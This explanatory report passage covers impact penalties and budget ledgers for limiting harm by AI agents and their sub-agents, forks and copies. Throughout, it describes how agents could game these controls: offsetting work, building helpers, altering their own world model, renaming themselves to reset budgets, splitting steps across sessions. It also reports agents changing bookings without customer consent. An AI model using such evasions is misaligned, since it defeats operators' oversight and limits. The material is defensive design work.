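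Turner later proposed using the agent's real task as the only auxiliary goal. Neutralising the penalty would then also prevent the agent from getting better at its task, so it would have little reason to build the helper. Critics replied that this version wouldn't prevent ordinary side effects such as breaking a vase, which may make no difference to the agent's ability to do its task.

Even an unintelligent helper, such as a scheduled script, might be enough, and Naiff and Goel note that the agent could instead persuade a person to act for it. An operator can count whatever the agent sets in motion against the agent's budget, but only if the operator can use the ledger to trace those effects back to the agent.

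### The choice of goals

The hotel could distinguish Monday from Tuesday by choosing two narrower goals, reading guests' letters and reading staff email. Suppose the value of each is 0.9 with full access and 0 without. On Monday, the value for letters falls to 0 and then recovers, so the net change is 0. On Tuesday, the value for letters falls by 0.9 and the value for email rises by 0.9, so the net change is 1.8 when the sizes of the two changes are added. The step charges add up to 1.8 on both days, so only the net measure distinguishes them. Access to payment records still adds nothing, because neither goal depends on it.

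Turner and colleagues succeeded with five random goals, which suggests that the goals may not need to be chosen very precisely, but they ran their tests in gridworlds with few things to change. In the real world, most random goals might concern details such as the exact positions of air molecules, and preserving the ability to control those would do little to protect a folder of contracts.

With a low discount factor, each value depends mainly on what the agent can do immediately, so Turner and colleagues' agent incurred a large penalty just for moving. In the crate test, a discount factor of about 0.996 worked best.

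Dividing the penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals gives an agent another way to game the score. If that total is 1.5, a change of 0.5 has a scaled penalty of 0.33. If the agent first doubles its abilities, raising the total to 3, the same change has a scaled penalty of only 0.17. Gaining those abilities adds a one-time penalty of 1.0, but it halves the penalty for every later action. A ledger can prevent this by fixing the divisor at the start of the day.

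### The choice of description

An impact score also depends on how the software describes the world. With relative reachability, deleting the hotel's folder puts half of all states out of reach if the description has one yes/no entry for the whole folder. If it has a separate entry for each of 100 contracts, the same deletion puts almost all of them out of reach.

A more detailed description of the world isn't always better. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so alter the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. The description therefore has to give more weight to what people care about.

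Small actions can also have large, unpredictable effects, for instance on the weather. If the score includes all of these effects, every action looks high-impact. Lindner and colleagues explain that a large penalty on impact then makes the agent do nothing, while a small one may fail to prevent real harm. Describing the world in less detail helps only partly, because even a coarse description may include the weather.

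Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to compare probabilities is more promising, because an email that doesn't change the chance of a storm then counts as having no impact on the weather. But Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021.

Naiff and Goel warn that if an agent calculates impact from its own model of the world, it has an incentive to change the model so that its actions appear harmless. An operator can avoid this by having separate software calculate the score, but that software needs a good enough model of its own.

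### Which failures require a capable agent

Some of these failures already occur in simple agents, while others require an agent that can predict its own score and plan around it.

| Failure | In a simple agent | In a capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Offsetting | Agents trained in small gridworlds already do it | It can find less obvious ways to undo its work |
| Delayed effects | The trial-and-error version of AUP already missed them | It can deliberately postpone effects |
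| Changes that cancel in the score | Possible by accident | It can choose changes because they cancel |
| Helpers | A scheduled script may be enough | It can build a helper that keeps many measured values level |
| Poorly chosen goals or description | The score is wrong whatever the agent's ability | It can search for harms that the score omits |
| Changes to the agent's own world model | Unlikely on purpose | A plausible way to lower the score |

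Better prediction can also make agents too cautious. Lindner and colleagues point out that when an agent foresees more of its effects, it also foresees more harmless ones, so a penalty on all change becomes harder to work under.

Even when an agent doesn't game a penalty, the penalty can make it much worse at its task without making it safer. On one difficult SafeLife task, Wainwright and Eckersley found that fairly mild penalties almost completely stopped agents from finding the exit and didn't improve their safety score.

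### Can impact be measured without human values?

Critics argue that no impact measure can separate harm from help unless it accounts for what people value. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two processes make the same amount of product, but one releases ten tonnes of oxygen and the other releases one tonne of poison. The AI will choose the poison because it weighs less. Raising the penalty eventually makes the AI shut the plant down, but never makes it prefer the oxygen process. The same penalty could also discourage benefits nobody had asked for, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

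Some critics also doubt that low impact is the right aim, because people will want AI to help with large problems. If AI is already changing the world quickly, a harmful outcome may involve no more total change than a good one.

Defenders reply that preserving people's options requires less knowledge than pursuing everything they value. Naiff and Goel give three reasons. First, the measure needs to be accurate mainly for low-impact actions, and overestimating impact is safer than underestimating it. Second, it can use proxies. The moon's disappearance would be a high-impact event even for someone who doesn't care about the moon itself, because it would affect other things. Third, people who disagree about whether an event is good may still agree that it is important. If they don't, the software can use the highest estimate.

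These reasons support a measure that needs less information about human values, but it would still need some, because someone has to decide which proxies matter and whose estimates count. If the measure used the highest estimate, any one of the hotel's 400 guests could make an action count as high-impact, and the agent might be able to do very little. A list of things that people must still be able to do seems more practical, though it wouldn't prevent the poisoning unless someone had thought to include breathing clean air.

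### Later assessments

Lindner and colleagues still considered impact penalties promising in 2021, but thought fundamental problems remained. They doubted, for example, that an operator could find the right weight λ by starting high and gradually lowering it, since the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

In some cases, no weight works. For example, a useful plan might earn 0.5 points with an impact of 1, while a harmful plan earns 1 point with an impact of 1.8.

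| Weight λ | Score of the useful plan | Score of the harmful plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.08 | Do nothing |
| 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.01 | Harmful plan |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.46 | Harmful plan |

The agent never chooses the useful plan, because the harmful one earns more reward per unit of impact. A hard cap anywhere from 1 to just under 1.8 would solve this, provided the impact scores are right. This is a good reason to use an impact measure in a ledger rather than in the agent's reward.

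Naiff and Goel also thought the approach was promising, at least in the medium term, but found that even defining low impact was difficult. They criticised existing work for paying too little attention to agents with imperfect models of the world. They suggested, among other things, training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact, but warned that a model may learn to exploit the classifier's errors.

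Turner came to see power-seeking as the main danger, so favoured penalizing an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. After finishing a series of essays on impact, Turner gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP could solve side-effect problems in a very wide range of real tasks for agents below human level, but only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

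Turner later added the more basic criticism that the original proposal had treated a reward function as if it specified the agent's goal. Rewards during training shape an agent's behaviour, but the agent may not end up trying to maximise them. Training with an impact penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will try to keep its impact low. A ledger doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to do, but it still needs an impact score that the agent can't easily game.

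## Sub-agents, copies and renewal: who is charged and for how long

Even a perfectly accurate impact score wouldn't limit the total impact if an agent could get a second budget. In ordinary use, a busy agent may start sub-agents for parts of its task, and an operator may run several copies of an agent or replace it with a new version. If each one starts with a full budget, the real limit is the budget times the number of agents, whatever the unit.

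Suppose the hotel's agent may cause up to 20 staff hours of residual loss a day, and hands all its work to ten sub-agents.

| Rule | Most that one sub-agent can lose | Most that all ten can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Each inherits the full budget | 20 hours | 200 hours |
| Each receives a tenth of the parent's budget | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Each has a cap of 5, and its charges also count against the parent's 20 | 5 hours | 20 hours |

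Under the first rule, if every sub-agent starts ten more, the resulting 111 agents can lose 2,220 hours between them. Privacy budgets multiply in the same way, as happened with the five analysts who shared their answers. Under the other two rules, the total stays at 20 hours no matter how many generations of sub-agents follow.

### Splitting a budget without duplicating it

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that follows the second rule. The library caps tokens, tool calls and dollars. When a parent agent hands work to a child agent, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's, so the two can't both use the same allowance. If the parent has a limit on something, the child must have one too.

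An early version accepted negative allowances. If a parent with 10 tool calls gave a child −5, the parent ended up with 15 and could make all of them, because the child's negative balance didn't cancel any calls. A check on the sum of the two balances would have missed this fault, since they still added up to 10. The next version accepted only finite amounts of zero or more.

Splitting the budget has practical drawbacks. If each of the hotel's sub-agents has 2 hours, none of them can delete a folder that would take 5 hours to rebuild, although the parent could have. One sub-agent may also run out while the other nine have unused hours.

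### Charging every ancestor

*Agent libOS* follows the third rule. Each charge counts against the agent that acts and every agent above it, so the sub-agents' caps can add up to more than their parent's budget. Ten sub-agents with caps of 5 hours each would be allowed to lose 50 hours by their caps alone, but the parent's budget stops them at 20. Hours that one sub-agent doesn't use remain available to the others.

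However, four busy sub-agents could use all 20 hours and leave nothing for the other six. An operator who expects this can reserve a minimum for each sub-agent. *Agent libOS* counts calls, bytes and computing time, which are poor measures of harm, but the same accounts would work for staff hours or disclosed bits.

### The containment theorem in *Bounded Agents*

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves that an agent further down a chain of delegation can never reach more than the agent above it. Each resource r has a charge b(r) between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the effect is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. For agent i in the chain, let Rᵢ be the resources it has permission to use, βᵢ its ceiling and uᵢ the budget already used. The resources within its reach are

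$$\text{Reach}_i=\{\,r\in R_i : b(r)\le \beta_i-u_i\,\}.$$

The theorem states that Reachᵢ always lies within Reachᵢ₋₁. It holds because a child's permissions and ceiling can't exceed its parent's, and the child's used budget starts at the parent's used amount. By default, each child's ceiling is 0.7 times its parent's.

Suppose the hotel's agent has a ceiling of 2.0 and has used 0.6. The next table assumes that its descendants haven't used anything yet.

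| Agent | Ceiling | Already used | Left | Costliest resource in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Production database (0.88) |
| Sub-agent | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | External email (0.78) |
| Sub-agent's sub-agent | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.38 | Calendar entry (0.14) |

An attacker who takes over the last agent in the chain can change a calendar but can't email anyone outside the company. Muruaga's software behaved as expected in all 99 test scenarios, which used chains of two to eight steps.

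But the theorem compares agents along one chain and doesn't limit the sum over siblings. Suppose the main agent has 1.4 left, enough for one external email. If it starts ten sub-agents with 0.8 left each, each can send an email, and the theorem still holds for every chain. To limit the total for an agent and its sub-agents, the ledger also has to split the agent's remaining budget among them or charge the agent for what its sub-agents do.

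### Replacement, forking and rollback

Agents that modify their own software raise the same problem over time. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two improved successors. Each successor passes its safety review and receives the original grant, so together they can spend 200 units.

The paper's design keeps the account separate from the software. Let G be the original grant, c everything the whole family has ever spent, and b the unspent allowance of each active version g. The ledger enforces

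$$c+\sum_{g} b_g\ \le\ G.$$

If the original agent uses 40 of its 100 units and then forks, its successors share the remaining 60. The ledger retires the original in the same step that activates the successors. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both the original and its successors able to act.

Rolling back an agent doesn't restore its budget either, because it doesn't undo actions such as sending emails. Suppose the operator restores yesterday's version of the agent, which had 80 units left when it was saved. Even if its files are identical, the ledger treats the restored agent as a new successor of the current one, so it can receive at most what the current one has left. Similarly, in *Agent libOS*, copies made from a saved state draw their budget from the current parent's and don't regain permissions that were later revoked.

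Unlike a number, a permission can't be divided between successors. If two successors both keep the permission to delete folders, they can delete twice as fast, and the sum above doesn't reflect this. The paper's prototype therefore lets only one active version hold each permission. It made the right decision in all 32 test cases, in two different software set-ups. Its guarantees hold only if every outside effect passes through the ledger.

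### Identity from a trusted component

All of these rules require the ledger to record correctly who is acting. Malhotra points out that if callers can state their own names, an agent that has used up its allowance can get a new one by changing its name. The limit then has no effect, though it still appears to work.

At Anthropic, according to Malhotra, every outgoing call from an agent passes through a proxy, a separate program that holds the real credentials and labels the call with the agent's identity. When the agent starts a job on the company's computing cluster, the cluster copies the label onto that job and onto any jobs it starts in turn. Quotas and alarms use this label, so ten child jobs share one allowance. The labelling also covers some of the helpers that an impact measure can miss, such as scheduled scripts, as long as they run on the company's own systems. It can't cover jobs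 that the agent starts with an outside provider, or people it persuades to act.

The proxy can also add a label for each session. This label helps staff find the session that is causing trouble, but it would be a bad basis for a lasting budget, because every new session would start with a full budget. Muruaga tried 24 kinds of attack on *Bounded Agents*, and the only one that succeeded split its steps between two sessions. Muruaga lists this as a known limitation, since the software keeps separate records for each session.

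### Agents that are safe alone but not together

In the simplest case, agents each stay within their own limits but their combined total is too high. The fifty purchasing agents in Mohammadi's simulation exceeded their company's limit this way, and a shared account stopped this. Other dangers come from how agents' powers combine, and a shared total doesn't reveal them.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, measures how widely an agent's powers are spread across an organisation. For two actions a and b on different resources, the distance is

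$$d(a,b)=F\cdot 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where D is the depth, in the organisation chart, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. An agent's score is the largest distance between any two actions that it can take itself or through agents it influences. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering both belong to operations, one level below the top, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, an agent whose powers span both departments scores 0.219, well below the limit of 0.5.

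In one pair of agents from the example, the first requests access to a restricted release and writes evidence into a review queue. The second reads that evidence and decides whether to grant access. Both agents score 0.219, but the first can influence the decision on its own request. In another pair, one agent can approve the other's access to a file that lists the contents of a software release.

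Parisel's method flags both pairs through a rule separate from the score, which checks whether one agent can approve another's access and whether either can influence the other. The score is a maximum, not a sum, so each pair scores only 0.219, below the limit of 0.5. Lowering the limit to 0.2 would also catch them, but it would flag a third pair in the example that has the same score and no such approval link. Parisel gives no numerical bound on what a group of agents can do together.

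*Bounded Agents* bans dangerous pairs of action types within a session, such as reading confidential documents and sending messages outside the company. The ban applies to the session's whole history, including what sub-agents did. In one benchmark, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had been fully compromised. With the ban in place, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero. But the list of banned pairs has to be complete. In another benchmark, removing one pair let 39.9% of attempted data thefts succeed. The checks also reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points, or by 13.9 if no person was available to approve exceptions.

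### How long a budget should last

The length of a budget's window determines which patterns of harm it can stop. A short window stops bursts. Malhotra recommends letting the capacity return automatically so that routine work can continue and people don't have to keep granting permanent extra access.

A budget that renews at a fixed time lets an agent use up two budgets in quick succession. If the hotel's agent is allowed to cause 20 hours of loss a day and its budget renews at midnight, it could cause 20 hours of loss at 11:59 pm and another 20 two minutes later. A rolling window prevents this by counting all the loss caused in the previous 24 hours.

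Catching a slow campaign requires a cap over a longer window than a day. The edits and emails on the example day add up to 7.2 hours, or 216 in a 30-day month. If an attacker adds 10 hours of damage a day, the daily total of 17.2 stays under the 20-hour cap, but a second cap of 300 hours a month would stop the agent on the 18th day. An attacker who added only 2 hours a day would stay under both caps, as the patient attacker in Mohammadi's test largely did by spreading a campaign over three windows. A lower monthly cap would catch this attacker, but it would also halt the agent in a busy month.

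Renewal itself makes sense only if whatever the budget protects also recovers.

| What the budget caps | When it can reasonably renew |
|---|---|
| Questions to staff | The next day, when people have time again |
| Permissions held at the same time | When an agent gives one up |
| Bits disclosed about a door code | When the hotel changes the code |
| Privacy loss about a guest's past stays | Never, because the facts don't change |
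| Deletions of folders without a backup | Never, because the folders don't come back |

Several of these budgets should therefore not renew on a fixed schedule. Changing a door code makes anything an outsider has learned about the old one useless, so the budget for it can restart when the code changes. A guest's diagnosis may stay sensitive for life, so the passage of time alone doesn't justify renewing the privacy budget that covers it. New guests can have new privacy budgets because no earlier answer used their records, but their arrival doesn't increase the analyst's budget for earlier guests.

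If an operator keeps renewing a budget for permanent harm, the total harm allowed grows without limit. Twenty staff hours a day is 7,300 a year, about what four full-time employees work. The hotel may be able to spare those hours, but someone should decide that deliberately. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* suggests one cap on what the active versions could still do now and another on the total the family uses over the lifetime of a grant. The hotel could likewise keep a daily cap to control pace and a lifetime cap on irreversible losses.

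### Who may raise a cap

An agent must not be able to raise its own cap or get a sub-agent to raise it. In *Bounded Agents*, outside software sets the caps at the start of a session, and an agent may give a sub-agent a lower cap than its own but never a higher one.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* lets the lifetime account restart at zero under a new grant if the agent doesn't control the issuer and every version under the old grant has stopped. Five successive grants of 100 units could therefore allow 500 in total, although the cap on what active versions can do at one time still applies. Because earlier use no longer counts, issuing a new grant is a much bigger decision than letting a rate limit refill, and someone more senior should probably make it.

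Usually the agent needs only one exception. In *Bounded Agents*, an approval for a high-impact action works once, for exactly the action and details that the person saw. Raising the hotel's cap from 20 hours to 30, by contrast, would permit another 10 hours of loss from any action. Such an approval doesn't override the budget, though, so an action that exceeds the cap would still need a separate allowance, like the one in Mohammadi's design.

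The approval also has to reach the ledger without the agent interpreting it. Sikaroudi tested airline customer-service agents that needed an explicit "yes" before changing a booking, while simulated customers pressured them to stop asking and just do it. A standard agent running on GPT-4.1 made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks. This never happened with *Concordat*, which withheld the tools for changing bookings until the customer's message contained a "yes". That result was guaranteed, because the same keyword test defined both the rule and the violations. The test would also accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a button for real use. A manager should likewise raise a budget by pressing a button in software that the agent can't operate.

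Another agent is a poor substitute for the manager because it may decide from notes the first agent wrote, as in Parisel's review queue.

### When a sub-agent breaks a rule

How a sub-agent's breach should count against its parent is still an open question. Kaptein and colleagues, who cap the expected number of policy violations across an organisation's agents, let each organisation decide how to divide responsibility.

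Suppose an agent hands ten tasks to sub-agents, and each task has a 4% chance of ending in a violation, so the expected number of violations is 0.4. If only the sub-agents' scores include these violations, the parent's score may be zero, and an agent can look safe by delegating everything risky. If the parent's score includes them too and the organisation adds up all eleven scores, the total may be as high as 0.8, because it counts the same violations twice. Accounts like those in *Agent libOS* avoid both errors because each charge appears in every ancestor's account and the organisation reads its total from the top account alone.

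It is harder to decide who is to blame for a breach, because a sub-agent may have ignored clear instructions, or its parent may have given it a task that it couldn't complete without one. The charge should be the same in both cases, since the hotel loses its folder either way. Whether to also reduce the parent's allowance for the next day is a separate decision that depends on evidence a running total doesn't contain. Kaptein and colleagues don't specify which tasks to stop when the shared budget runs out, and unless someone decides, the last hours go to whichever sub-agent requests them first.

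*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* is clearer about what happens when the parent commits a breach. When someone revokes an agent's authority, every descendant whose authority depends on it also loses authority, including copies that were offline at the time and try to act later.

A sub-agent has to pass some information up the chain along with its charges. Kaptein and colleagues would include at least the highest sensitivity of the data it has read, and whether it has seen anything from one side of an information barrier, such as the one between a bank's advisers and its traders. Suppose one of the hotel's sub-agents reads a guest's medical note and returns a summary. The ledger should treat the parent as if it had read the note itself. Otherwise the parent could email the summary to anyone without using any of the hotel's disclosure budget for guest records.
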